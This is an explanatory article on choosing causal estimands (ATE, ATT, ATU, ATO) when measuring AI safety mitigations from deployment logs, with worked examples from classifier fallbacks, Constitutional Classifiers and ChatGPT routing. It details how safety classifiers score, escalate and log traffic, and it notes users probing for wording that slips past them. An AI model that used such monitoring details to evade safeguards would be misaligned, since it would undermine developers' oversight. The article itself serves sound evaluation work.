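# Average and treated-only effects when measuring a safety mitigation from deployment logs

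## Why a log comparison needs a stated population

A safety mitigation is a change to what a deployed AI system does, made to reduce harm. It may block a request, hand it to a weaker model, or show a crisis line number to a user who seems to be in danger. Most mitigations act on a small share of traffic. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, screens each message, and the mitigation fires only when the classifier flags one. Developers also keep deployment logs, which record what users sent, what the system returned and sometimes whether the mitigation fired. One way to test whether a mitigation works is to compare logged conversations where it fired with those where it did not. This comparison is easy to get wrong, and even a correct one gives an average over a particular set of conversations, which a reader cannot use without knowing which set it is.

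Anthropic's large language model Claude Fable 5 is one example. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards against tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Programmers who called the model directly got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the fallback triggered on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 has a similar fallback for cybersecurity, which is triggered less often.

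### One conversation, two outcomes

Suppose a user asks how to grow a certain bacterium, and the evaluator defines an outcome Y that is 1 if the reply contains detail someone could use to do harm and 0 if it does not. The conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the value Y would take if the mitigation fired, and Y(0) is the value if it did not. The mitigation's effect on this conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). A value of −1 means the mitigation prevented a harmful reply. A value of 0 means it made no difference, perhaps because the user was a student with an innocent question or because the model would have refused anyway. A value of +1 means it caused a harmful reply, which could happen if the substitute model gave detail that the original model would have withheld.

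The log holds only one of these values. If the mitigation fired, the log contains Y(1). More detailed logging would not capture Y(0), because the events that would have produced it never happened.

Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, illustrates the same difficulty with a fictitious prenatal programme. Half of a set of hospitals use the programme, and 2.3 newborns per 1,000 die in them, against 2.6 per 1,000 in the others. The difference of −0.3 is between two different sets of hospitals, whereas the programme's effect is the difference between outcomes in the same hospitals with and without it. If the programme had been assigned at random, the two differences would agree on average, because the groups would tend to be alike and each could stand in for what would have happened to the other. But if specialist referral hospitals, which have better results anyway, were much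 more likely to adopt the programme, part of the −0.3 would come from the kind of hospital.

The kind of hospital is a confounder in this example because it affects both who gets the treatment and how things turn out. In deployment logs, the most worrying confounder is the user's intent. A person set on misuse tends to write messages that classifiers flag, and also tends to keep pushing until the model gives a harmful reply. To use invented numbers, suppose 4% of conversations where the mitigation fired end in a harmful reply, and 10% of them would have without it. The mitigation prevented more than half of the harm in those conversations. But if only 0.1% of the other conversations end in a harmful reply, comparing the two groups makes the mitigation look harmful.

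The usual remedy is to compare conversations with similar recorded features, such as topic, language or length. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that the mitigation fires on a conversation with recorded features x. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a tool for dimension reduction. An evaluator who can't find two conversations that match on forty features can look for two with the same score instead. If the method works, the conversations where the mitigation fired and those where it didn't end up with similar recorded features, which statisticians call balance. This doesn't guarantee that the two groups have similar intent, which no log records directly.

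These comparisons require overlap, also called positivity, which means that comparable conversations exist both with and without the mitigation, so that e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Overlap failed for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a test in which a model must rebuild source code from a compiled program. *交白卷也排第一？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier blocked all 200 tasks. For tasks of that kind e(x) was 1, and there were no similar unblocked tasks to show what the model would otherwise have done.

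A lack of overlap can also change which population a study describes without anyone noticing. In another version of Labrecque's example, no ordinary hospital adopts the programme, and it has no effect in specialist hospitals. An analyst who puts all the hospitals into one regression estimates an effect of zero and may conclude that the programme works nowhere, even though the estimate describes only the specialist hospitals.

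Before computing anything, an evaluator should define the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study will estimate, including the population it averages over. Researchers most often choose between two estimands. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean effect of firing the mitigation on every conversation in the population rather than on none. The average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT, is the mean effect among the conversations where the mitigation actually fired.

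### The diverted tasks on Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long professional tasks, which experts in 55 fields supplied from projects they had completed. An AI agent works on each task in a virtual machine and passes only if its result earns full credit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the public tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. These scores date from June 2026 and are no longer a current ranking. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, now lists a revised version with 122 tasks.

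Fable 5's 22.0% pass rate combines tasks it answered by itself with tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 partway through. The safeguards diverted some science tasks because they classified them as cybersecurity or biology. The program running the agent recorded each switch in a separate log event, so the evaluators had to go through the logs to sort the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 answered by itself and 17.6% on the diverted tasks.

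It is tempting to read the 5.2-point gap as the price of diversion. To see why that is a mistake, let c be the percentage of the diverted tasks that Fable 5 would have passed if the safeguards had left it alone. Then

17.6 − 22.8 = (17.6 − c) + (c − 22.8).

The term 17.6 − c is the effect of diversion on the diverted tasks. The term c − 22.8 is selection bias. It compares the two groups of tasks with Fable 5 doing all the work in both, so it does not depend on diversion. If c were 30, the effect of diversion would be −12.4 points, far larger than the 5.2-point gap. If c were 17.6, the effect would be zero. Outside testers could not measure c, because that requires the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public.

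The piles differ in subject because the safeguards picked tasks by subject, and scores on this benchmark vary widely by subject. Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5's average scores ranged from below 25% in education to between 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment. These scores include partial credit, so they run higher than pass rates. Difficulty also matters, since Fable 5 passed 34.3% of the tasks in the easiest tier and none in the hardest. Swapping 15 in every 100 tasks from the easiest tier for tasks from the hardest would lower a pass rate by about 5.1 points, nearly the whole gap, whichever model answered.

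One piece of evidence suggests that selection bias may be small here. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 23.8% for GPT-5.5, compared with 22.8% for Fable 5, apparently on the same undiverted tasks. Anthropic's safeguards don't apply to GPT-5.5, and its pass rate over all tasks was 24.0%. It must therefore have passed roughly 24% to 25% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted, so the diverted and undiverted tasks were about equally hard for it. If the same was true of Fable 5, then c was close to 22.8 and the gap is close to the effect. However, this evidence comes from a different model. Sun and colleagues report that the two models have similar strengths across domains, but Fable 5's profile already includes whatever Opus 4.8 contributed.

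The published figures are also not fully consistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. With a 35% diverted share, pass rates of 22.8% on undiverted tasks and 17.6% on diverted ones average to 21.0%, not 22.0%. An average of 22.0% would require a diverted share of about 15%. Retries may explain some of this. According to a note on the benchmark's leaderboard, quoted by 机器之心, the testers kept rerunning blocked runs until they finished, so a task could be refused at some point and still be counted as undiverted. The public set has only 152 tasks, so about 23 to 53 were diverted, and the 5.2-point gap amounts to between one and three passes.

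It is also not quite clear what "diverted" means. The switch came mid-task, so some diverted tasks were mostly Fable 5's work and others mostly Opus 4.8's. The leaderboard note also warned that Anthropic might be serving a weaker variant invisibly, in which case some treated tasks would be counted as untreated. Such mislabelling can greatly distort the estimated effect. In Labrecque's example, misclassifying 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group shrinks the apparent effect from −0.3 to −0.18.

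### Why evaluators turn to logs, and whose effect they find

A tester can run the same benchmark tasks more than once. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with added safeguards, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two versions on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The pass rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involve debugging from a system's monitoring data, and from 61.33% to 59.33% on integration tasks. The comparison has no selection bias because both versions were given the same tasks. It measures the difference between the two releases over all the tasks in a category, whether or not the safeguards blocked them, and that difference includes the effect of anything else Anthropic changed in between.

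A mitigation's effect is harder to measure in live conversations, because the same user in distress cannot be observed both with and without a crisis message. The standard substitute is to randomize which flagged conversations get the mitigation. Developers often have no such experiment, because it means withholding protection from people the classifier has just flagged as at risk, or giving a full answer to someone who may be trying to make a pathogen. Where the stakes are lower, a developer can withhold the mitigation from a small random share of traffic. Otherwise the evaluator has only the logs, in which the mitigation fired on exactly the conversations that looked most different from the rest.

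Even an evaluator who has dealt with all of the confounding must still choose a population, and the figures from Agents' Last Exam show how much the estimate depends on that choice. If we follow the hint from GPT-5.5 and assume that Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, the same rate as on the others, then the effect of diversion on the diverted tasks (the ATT) is −5.2 points. Averaged over every task in the benchmark, most of which the safeguards never affected, switching the safeguards on lowers the pass rate by 0.8 points, from 22.8% to the blended 22.0%. If every task were diverted, Opus 4.8 would handle them all and pass 15.8%, so the ATE is about −7 points.

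The spread can be much wider than that. The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A company that uses the model for bookkeeping could reasonably use the change in the overall index to estimate how refusals would affect it, but the same figure would badly mislead a biology department. So when an evaluator reports "the effect of the mitigation" from a log, the reader still needs to know whose conversations it describes.

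## How a mitigation is triggered and what the logs record

A trigger usually scores each message for how dangerous it looks and fires when the score crosses a threshold. The details of the trigger determine which conversations are in the treated group, and the logging determines how much an evaluator can find out about them. Anthropic has published such details for its Constitutional Classifiers and for the fallback in Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI has published them for the safety router in ChatGPT.

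### From score to refusal

Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a user asks Sonnet 4.5 how to grow a certain bacterium. As the model processes the question and writes its answer, it computes internal values, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe, a very small classifier, takes a weighted sum of these activations to produce a score, z_probe, at every token. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes, so Anthropic can run it on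 all traffic.

If z_probe stays below a threshold, the user gets the ordinary answer. If it goes above, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which assesses the question and the answer together. The final score is a weighted average:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

On this scale, 0 means even odds that the exchange is harmful, and higher numbers mean it is more likely to be harmful. If z_final crosses a second threshold, the system flags the exchange and, when live, cuts off the answer.

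Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original system. Escalation alone changes nothing for the user, so counting every escalated exchange as treated would make the treated group about 110 times too large.

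The system refused none of those 50, because Anthropic was running it in shadow mode. In shadow mode, a trigger runs on live traffic and the developer records when it would have fired, but the trigger takes no action. Developers do this partly because test data is a poor guide to real traffic. When Anthropic ran an experimental nuclear weapons classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic, it flagged some benign conversations. Anthropic cites recent events in the Middle East as one example of what prompted them. A shadow log identifies the conversations that the mitigation would have stopped and shows how they went without it, which is Y(0), but it doesn't contain Y(1). The flag rate may also change once the system starts refusing, since people often rephrase and try again after a refusal.

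Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. The two rates might be almost equal because nearly all traffic is harmless, but they imply very different treated groups. If the summary's wording is correct, all 50 flags would be false alarms, and triggering the mitigation on them could not prevent any harm. The paper's definition also counts correct flags among the 50.

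### Switching to another model

ChatGPT's router responds to a flag by changing which model answers. OpenAI's Nick Turley said the system may switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It does so message by message, and the switch is temporary. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks, but The Decoder reported that it does not notify users of a switch. A researcher who collects transcripts from users may therefore be unable to tell which replies came from a model the router switched to.

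The meaning of "routed" also changed within weeks. OpenAI first announced that, whichever model the user had picked, it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), it was sending them to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. Responses without routing changed too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced an update to the default model that, together with related work, had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. So a log covering that autumn mixes different values of both Y(1) and Y(0).

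Fable 5's safeguards make a similar switch, but to a less capable model. At launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At that time, all flagged requests that fell back went to Opus 4.8. The fallback model now depends on the subject of the request, and the same rules cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Opus 5 handles flagged requests in biology and chemistry and for a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, while Opus 4.8 handles those in offensive cybersecurity. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning outright.

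Many of the people in Fable 5's treated group are harmless, as Anthropic expected. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. This margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. On 1 July, Anthropic deployed a retrained cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier in August. A log that runs from June to September therefore combines data from at least three versions of the trigger.

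A safeguard can fire rarely on average but often on particular kinds of traffic. The safeguards that fired in under 5% of sessions blocked every task on ProgramBench, so a firing rate depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier.

### What happens instead of the full answer

To define an effect, an evaluator has to specify what happens when the mitigation fires and what happens when it doesn't. In Fable 5, several things can happen when it fires. The request may fall back to Opus, but programmers who haven't set up a fallback get a refusal instead. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. Opus models have their own safeguards, which may block the request too.

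These versions can have different effects on the same conversation. In the bacterium example, a refusal guarantees that the reply contains no harmful detail, whereas a fallback reply may still contain some, depending on the Opus model's knowledge and what it refuses to answer. An evaluator who reports one effect for "firing" is averaging over all these versions, with weights that depend on how customers set up their software.

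The main model may also decline a request on its own, without a classifier. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, note that refusals by the model and by a classifier have the same stop reason in the record. An evaluator who sorted conversations by that field alone would put some untreated refusals, which belong in Y(0), in the treated group. The record's category field can help separate them, but it can also be empty.

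### One firing, many affected replies

The published rates use different units. Cunningham and colleagues report a share of queries, while Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 is a share of sessions. ChatGPT's router acts on messages.

Suppose each message has an independent 0.5% chance of firing a trigger, and every session has ten messages. The share of sessions with at least one firing is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. The trigger's rate is therefore 0.5% if the developer counts messages and about 4.9% if the developer counts sessions. In practice, suspicious messages cluster in a few sessions, which would make the session rate lower.

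Switching models adds a further problem because the switch can outlast the message that caused it. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. For programmers who use the fallback, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing", in which the system sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a fallback. The record of these later replies contains no marker of a switch.

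If the trigger fires on the third message of a 20-message conversation and sticky routing covers the rest, it fires on 5% of messages, but Opus writes 18 of the 20 replies, or 90%. If the unit is the conversation, the whole conversation counts as treated. An evaluator who looked only for switch markers would put 17 Opus replies in the untreated group. Bricken and colleagues warn programmers about this kind of error and recommend using the list of attempts attached to each response, which shows the models that ran. Outside testers can do something similar with Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records which model served each generation.

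The mitigation may also affect only part of a session. When several AI agents work together in one session, only the agent whose request was refused moves to the fallback model, and the others continue on Fable 5.

Retries are a reason to consider the user as the unit of analysis. Anthropic suggests editing and resending a message that triggers the safeguards. If the edited version passes, the log holds one message where the mitigation fired and a very similar one where it didn't. The second message exists only because the mitigation fired on the first, so comparing the two as a matched pair can't show what would have happened without the mitigation. Grouping all of a user's messages keeps both attempts on the same side of the comparison, but it dilutes the treatment, since most messages from a treated user never triggered anything.

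### When the comparison starts

In a conversation where the mitigation fired, the obvious point to start counting outcomes is when it fired. The analyst has to choose a starting point for conversations where it never fired, and a careless choice can make the mitigation appear to have an effect when it has none.

A mitigation that fires on 1% of messages at random and changes nothing can still look dangerous. A conversation with two messages has a 2% chance of being in the treated group, while one with 50 messages has a chance of about 39%. Long conversations also contain more replies that could be harmful, so if the evaluator counts harmful replies over whole conversations, the treated group will have more of them. This difference comes from conversation length, not user intent. The same mistake can make a mitigation look good. If the outcome is whether people keep using the product for at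 least eight messages, everyone whose first firing came at the eighth message has already succeeded. Epidemiologists call this second version immortal time bias, because patients in a medical study have to survive long enough to receive the treatment.

The evaluator can fix this by giving both groups the same starting point. If the mitigation fires at the eighth message of one conversation, the evaluator can compare it with conversations that reached an eighth message without triggering the mitigation, and count outcomes only from that point. The comparison conversations may trigger the mitigation later, so the evaluator must also decide whether to keep following them after that.

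A classifier that monitors the answer can fire partway through it, so even "the eighth message" is not quite precise enough. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes refusals that arrive before any output from those that arrive mid-answer. After a mid-answer refusal, the fallback model continues from the partial text if the programmer is receiving the answer as the model writes it. Otherwise, the system drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again. A user who sees the answer as it is written may therefore have read something harmful before the mitigation fired. Whether that counts against the mitigation depends on whether the evaluator starts measuring at the user's message or at the firing.

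### What the trigger responded to, and what the log kept

Conversations with similar prompts may not be comparable, because text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Anthropic's safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memory and content from connected services. One user can type "summarize this" and attach a paper on toxicology, while thousands of others type the same words and attach a sales report. In an automated task, the user may not have seen the text that triggered the fallback.

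A trigger can also depend on things outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so two users with the same prompt and file may have different chances of a fallback. For ChatGPT, the relevant evidence may be several messages back, because OpenAI has worked on recognizing risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only from signals spread across a conversation.

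An evaluator needs the full input to the trigger as it stood just before the trigger fired. Later information doesn't belong among the features used for matching, because the mitigation may have changed it. For example, if users give up after a fallback to a weaker model, their conversations are shorter because of the mitigation, and comparing only conversations of equal length would hide part of the effect. The length of the final answer and the user's rating of it have the same problem. The number of messages before the trigger fired can be used, unless the mitigation had already fired earlier in the conversation.

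Some of this information may be gone by the time an evaluation starts. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. Customers' own records have gaps too. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a successful fallback that names both models but gives no reason for the switch. The current version adds the category, such as cybersecurity or biology.

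Neither version lists the classifier's score among the fields that customers receive, so customers can't tell a conversation that scored just below the threshold from one that scored far below it. Anthropic can log more, but even a complete internal log would lack some scores because the system has two stages. The probe scores every exchange, but the second classifier scores only those the probe escalates, so for Sonnet 4.5, z_final would exist for about 5.5% of traffic. Because z_final also changes as the answer grows, an evaluator would want its highest value, along with the threshold and classifier version in use at the time.

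### Armed and fired

A mitigation is armed on a conversation if the developer has switched it on for that traffic, and it has fired if it then acts. Arming and firing are different treatments. A developer deciding whether to launch needs to know the effect of deploying the mitigation, which an evaluator can measure by comparing armed traffic with similar traffic where the mitigation is off. Comparing fired with unfired conversations measures the intervention's effect on conversations that receive it, if the evaluator can deal with the confounding. When the mitigation rarely fires, its effect can be large on the conversations where it does but tiny on average across all armed traffic.

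The two can also differ because arming the mitigation may affect conversations in which it never fires. Some users will learn which topics lead to a fallback and avoid them, or take those questions to another company's model. Others will look for wording that gets past the classifier. These changes are effects of deployment, but comparing fired and unfired conversations within armed traffic does not measure them.

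How much users adapt probably depends on whether they can see the mitigation act. When Fable 5 launched, one safeguard made the model less effective on requests related to frontier language model development without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback after protests. Anthropic had preferred the invisible version because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust. While the invisible version was in use, a customer studying its own logs would have counted the affected replies as ordinary Fable 5 answers.

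Logs can also fail to show that a mitigation was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic.

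In a table with one column for "fired", all 133 million exchanges would have the same entry as a harmless chat that the classifiers had checked and passed. Even for an evaluator who knew about the setting, they would be a poor unarmed comparison group, because most of the dangerous-looking transcripts came from staff or testers, whose conversations reveal little about what ordinary users would do with the classifiers off. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message that people had sent on the platforms, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, about 95% came from two groups: 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the models by trying to make them misbehave.

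## What each effect averages over

A mitigation rarely has the same effect on every conversation. It may prevent a lot of harm among people trying to misuse a model and none among people asking about recipes. The average effect therefore depends on how much weight each kind of conversation gets. The ATE, the ATT and two other common estimands use different weights, so the same log can give very different values for all four.

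### A log with three risk bands

Suppose an evaluator has a log of 100,000 conversations and sorts them into three bands by how risky they looked before the trigger could fire. The outcome is whether a conversation ends in a harmful reply. Because the numbers are invented, the table can show both potential outcomes, whereas a real log records only one for each conversation.

| Risk band | Conversations | Chance of firing, e(x) | Firings | Harm without firing | Harm with firing | Effect in points |
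|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 40% | 10% | −30 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 8% | 3% | −5 |
| Low | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |

The mitigation fires 1,790 times, or on 1.79% of conversations. We assume that within a band, chance alone decides which conversations it fires on, so each band has a single effect, the same for conversations where it fired and those where it didn't. An evaluator with a real log can't take this assumption for granted, because users' intent may differ within a band.

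The mitigation reduces harm in two bands and increases it in none, yet a raw comparison makes it look harmful. About 107 of the 1,790 conversations where it fired (5.98%) end in a harmful reply, compared with about 818 of the other 98,210 (0.83%), a difference of 5.15 percentage points.

The explanation is the same as for the diverted tasks on Agents' Last Exam. Without the mitigation, about 392 of the 1,790 conversations would have ended in a harmful reply, or 21.90%. Firing lowered that rate by 15.92 points, but these conversations would otherwise have been 21.07 points worse than the rest:

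−15.92 + 21.07 = +5.15.

*Demystifying causal inference estimands* (Heiss, 2024) has a similar reversal in an example with only eight people. The treatment raises the outcome by 5 on average, but the treated people score 1.25 lower than the untreated.

The term "selection bias" has two meanings here. *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies* (Tian, Yang and Ding, 2026) uses it for differences in potential outcomes between the two groups, such as the 21.07 points above. Heiss uses it for the difference between the ATE and the ATT, which is 15.17 points in this log. The second difference exists because the effect varies between conversations, and it could be large even if both groups would have had the same rate of harm without the mitigation.

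### Four sets of weights

Let τ(x) be the mean effect among conversations with recorded features x. In this log, x is just the risk band, so τ(x) is −30, −5 or 0 points. Let p be the share of conversations where the mitigation fires, here 0.0179, and let E[ ] be the average over all 100,000 conversations.

The ATE counts every conversation equally:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[τ(x)]

= (1,000 × −30 + 9,000 × −5 + 90,000 × 0) / 100,000 = −0.75 points.

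The ATT counts only the conversations where the mitigation fired. Each band contributes in proportion to its number of firings, so the formula multiplies the effect by the propensity score:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | fired] = E[e(x)τ(x)] / p

= (800 × −30 + 900 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 1,790 = −15.9 points.

The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU), which some authors call the ATC, with C for "controls", does the same for the conversations where the mitigation did not fire:

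ATU = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | not fired] = E[(1 − e(x))τ(x)] / (1 − p)

= (200 × −30 + 8,100 × −5 + 89,910 × 0) / 98,210 = −0.47 points.

The fourth estimand is the average treatment effect in the overlap population (ATO), which Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) proposed in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*. It multiplies each effect by e(x)(1 − e(x)). This weight is largest, at 0.25, for a conversation with an even chance of triggering the mitigation, and it falls to zero where firing is certain or impossible:

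ATO = E[e(x)(1 − e(x))τ(x)] / E[e(x)(1 − e(x))]

= (160 × −30 + 810 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 1,060 = −8.3 points.

The 160, for example, is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2.

Li and colleagues show that all four are cases of one formula. The analyst picks a function h(x) that sets how much each kind of conversation counts, and then computes

τ_h = E[h(x)τ(x)] / E[h(x)].

| Estimand | h(x) | High band's share of the weight | Medium | Low | Result in points |
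|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | −0.75 |
| ATT | e(x) | 44.7% | 50.3% | 5.0% | −15.9 |
| ATU | 1 − e(x) | 0.2% | 8.2% | 91.5% | −0.47 |
| ATO | e(x)(1 − e(x)) | 15.1% | 76.4% | 8.5% | −8.3 |

The ATT is 21 times the ATE, although both average the same three effects. The ATE is small because 90% of its weight goes to conversations with almost no harm to prevent.

The ATO's population is harder to describe in words. Each high-band conversation gets more weight than a medium-band one (0.16 against 0.09), but the medium band has nine times as many conversations and carries three quarters of the total weight. This ATO therefore mostly describes conversations where the mitigation fires one time in ten, which most readers would not picture on hearing "about as likely to fire as not". *Planning the Analysis*, a guide from Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science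 (IQSS), calls the scope of the ATO limited and sometimes vague. It also notes that ATO estimates tend to be the least biased and most precise of the four, which is why analysts use them.

That precision has a drawback, which Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2024) call "estimand mismatch" in *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection*. It is the gap between the effect someone wanted and the effect the method targets, and they split an estimate's total error into this mismatch and ordinary statistical bias. If a developer wants the ATT of this mitigation and the evaluator reports the ATO, the mismatch is 7.6 points, and a larger log would not shrink it.

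A low overall firing rate doesn't bring the ATO close to the ATT either. Their weights are close only where e(x) is small, because the ATO's extra factor, 1 − e(x), is then close to 1. This mitigation fires on under 2% of traffic but on 80% of the high band, where that factor removes four fifths of the weight. If it fired on only 8% of the high band, the ATT and the ATO would both be about −6.4 points.

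The ATE always lies between the ATT and the ATU, because it is a weighted average of them:

ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

The ATO does not always lie between the ATT and the ATU. Tian and colleagues prove that it does if the effect moves steadily in one direction as the propensity score rises, as it does in this log. But suppose the model already refuses everything in the high band on its own, so the mitigation changes nothing there. The ATT is then −2.5 points and the ATU −0.4, while the ATO is −3.8, larger in magnitude than either. An evaluator who treats the ATO as a compromise between the other two can therefore overstate the mitigation's overall average effect.

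### The decision each effect informs

*Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies* (Greifer and Stuart, 2021) advises medical researchers on choosing among these four effects. The choice depends on whose treatment might change. *Causal estimands*, a chapter of the online textbook *Causal Inference in R*, draws on this guidance to give an example question for each effect.

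The ATT can help decide, for example, whether doctors should stop recommending a treatment to the people who now receive it, or whether a developer should keep or remove a mitigation where it now fires. In the three-band log, removing the mitigation would raise the rate of harm by 15.9 points in 1,790 conversations, or 285 more harmful replies. In their lecture slides *Some Population-Level Treatment Effects*, Von Gaudecker and Zimmermann describe the ATT as the effect of shutting down the existing programme. They add that it depends on who is currently treated, so a developer who moves the trigger's threshold also changes the ATT.

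The ATU, by contrast, is useful for deciding whether to extend the treatment to people who don't receive it. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Causal Effects* give the example of making a car safety measure compulsory. Drivers who already use it would carry on as before, so the relevant effect is the effect on those who don't.

Extending the mitigation to the other 98,210 conversations would prevent 465 more harmful replies, on top of the 285 it prevents now. But each one prevented would take about 211 firings, compared with about 6 now. Most of those extra firings would give a refusal or a weaker model's answer to somebody with an ordinary question. The developer would need to estimate this harm to users separately, with an outcome such as whether the user got a usable answer.

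The ATU also assumes that the developer extends the mitigation to everyone. If the developer could extend it to only the 200 high-risk conversations that the trigger missed, it would prevent 60 harmful replies, or one for every 3.3 firings. The ATU of −0.47 does not reflect this, because those 200 conversations make up 0.2% of its weight.

The ATE suits a choice between treating everyone and treating no one. Some safety measures present that choice, such as OpenAI's update to ChatGPT's default model, which had no trigger. For a mitigation that fires selectively, the ATE often measures the effect of a policy nobody would adopt. Li and colleagues make this objection about medicine, where switching every patient to one treatment is rarely conceivable and doctors may know that the treatment harms some patients. If the mitigation is a fallback to a weaker model, firing it on every conversation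 would mean withdrawing the stronger model.

The epidemiological study *Quantifying excess TB prevalence among people living with HIV on ART* is an extreme example of this problem. Its "treated" group was people with HIV who were taking antiretroviral therapy, so the ATE compared a population in which everyone has HIV with one in which nobody does. The researchers judged the first scenario unrealistic and made the ATT their primary estimand.

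If the mitigation were already running, even a developer who wanted universal firing would not see the rate of harm change by the full ATE. Moving from the current trigger to universal firing changes the rate by (1 − p) × ATU, which is −0.465 points here, while the ATE is −0.75 points.

The matching question for the ATO is whether patients at "clinical equipoise", those whom doctors are unsure how to treat, should get the treatment. Li and colleagues argue that this group is often the one that matters for policy. The analogy is weaker for a classifier. A propensity score of 0.5 means that the mitigation fires on half of the conversations with a given set of recorded features, but the classifier may still have scored each one decisively, based on something the log leaves out. Barnard and colleagues raise a related concern about medicine, that it is unclear what being at equipoise means if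 doctors assign treatments inequitably across demographic groups.

The choice of population can change a study's conclusion as well as the size of the estimated effect. marginaleffects' *Causal inference with G-computation*, a chapter in a guide to statistical software, reanalyses a survey of lottery players to estimate how a big prize affects later earnings from work. On the survey's earnings scale, the estimated effect is −9.5 for winners (95% confidence interval −13.1 to −5.9) and −4.9 for non-winners (−10.0 to 0.2). The second interval includes zero, so a reader who saw only the ATU could reasonably doubt that prizes reduce earnings.

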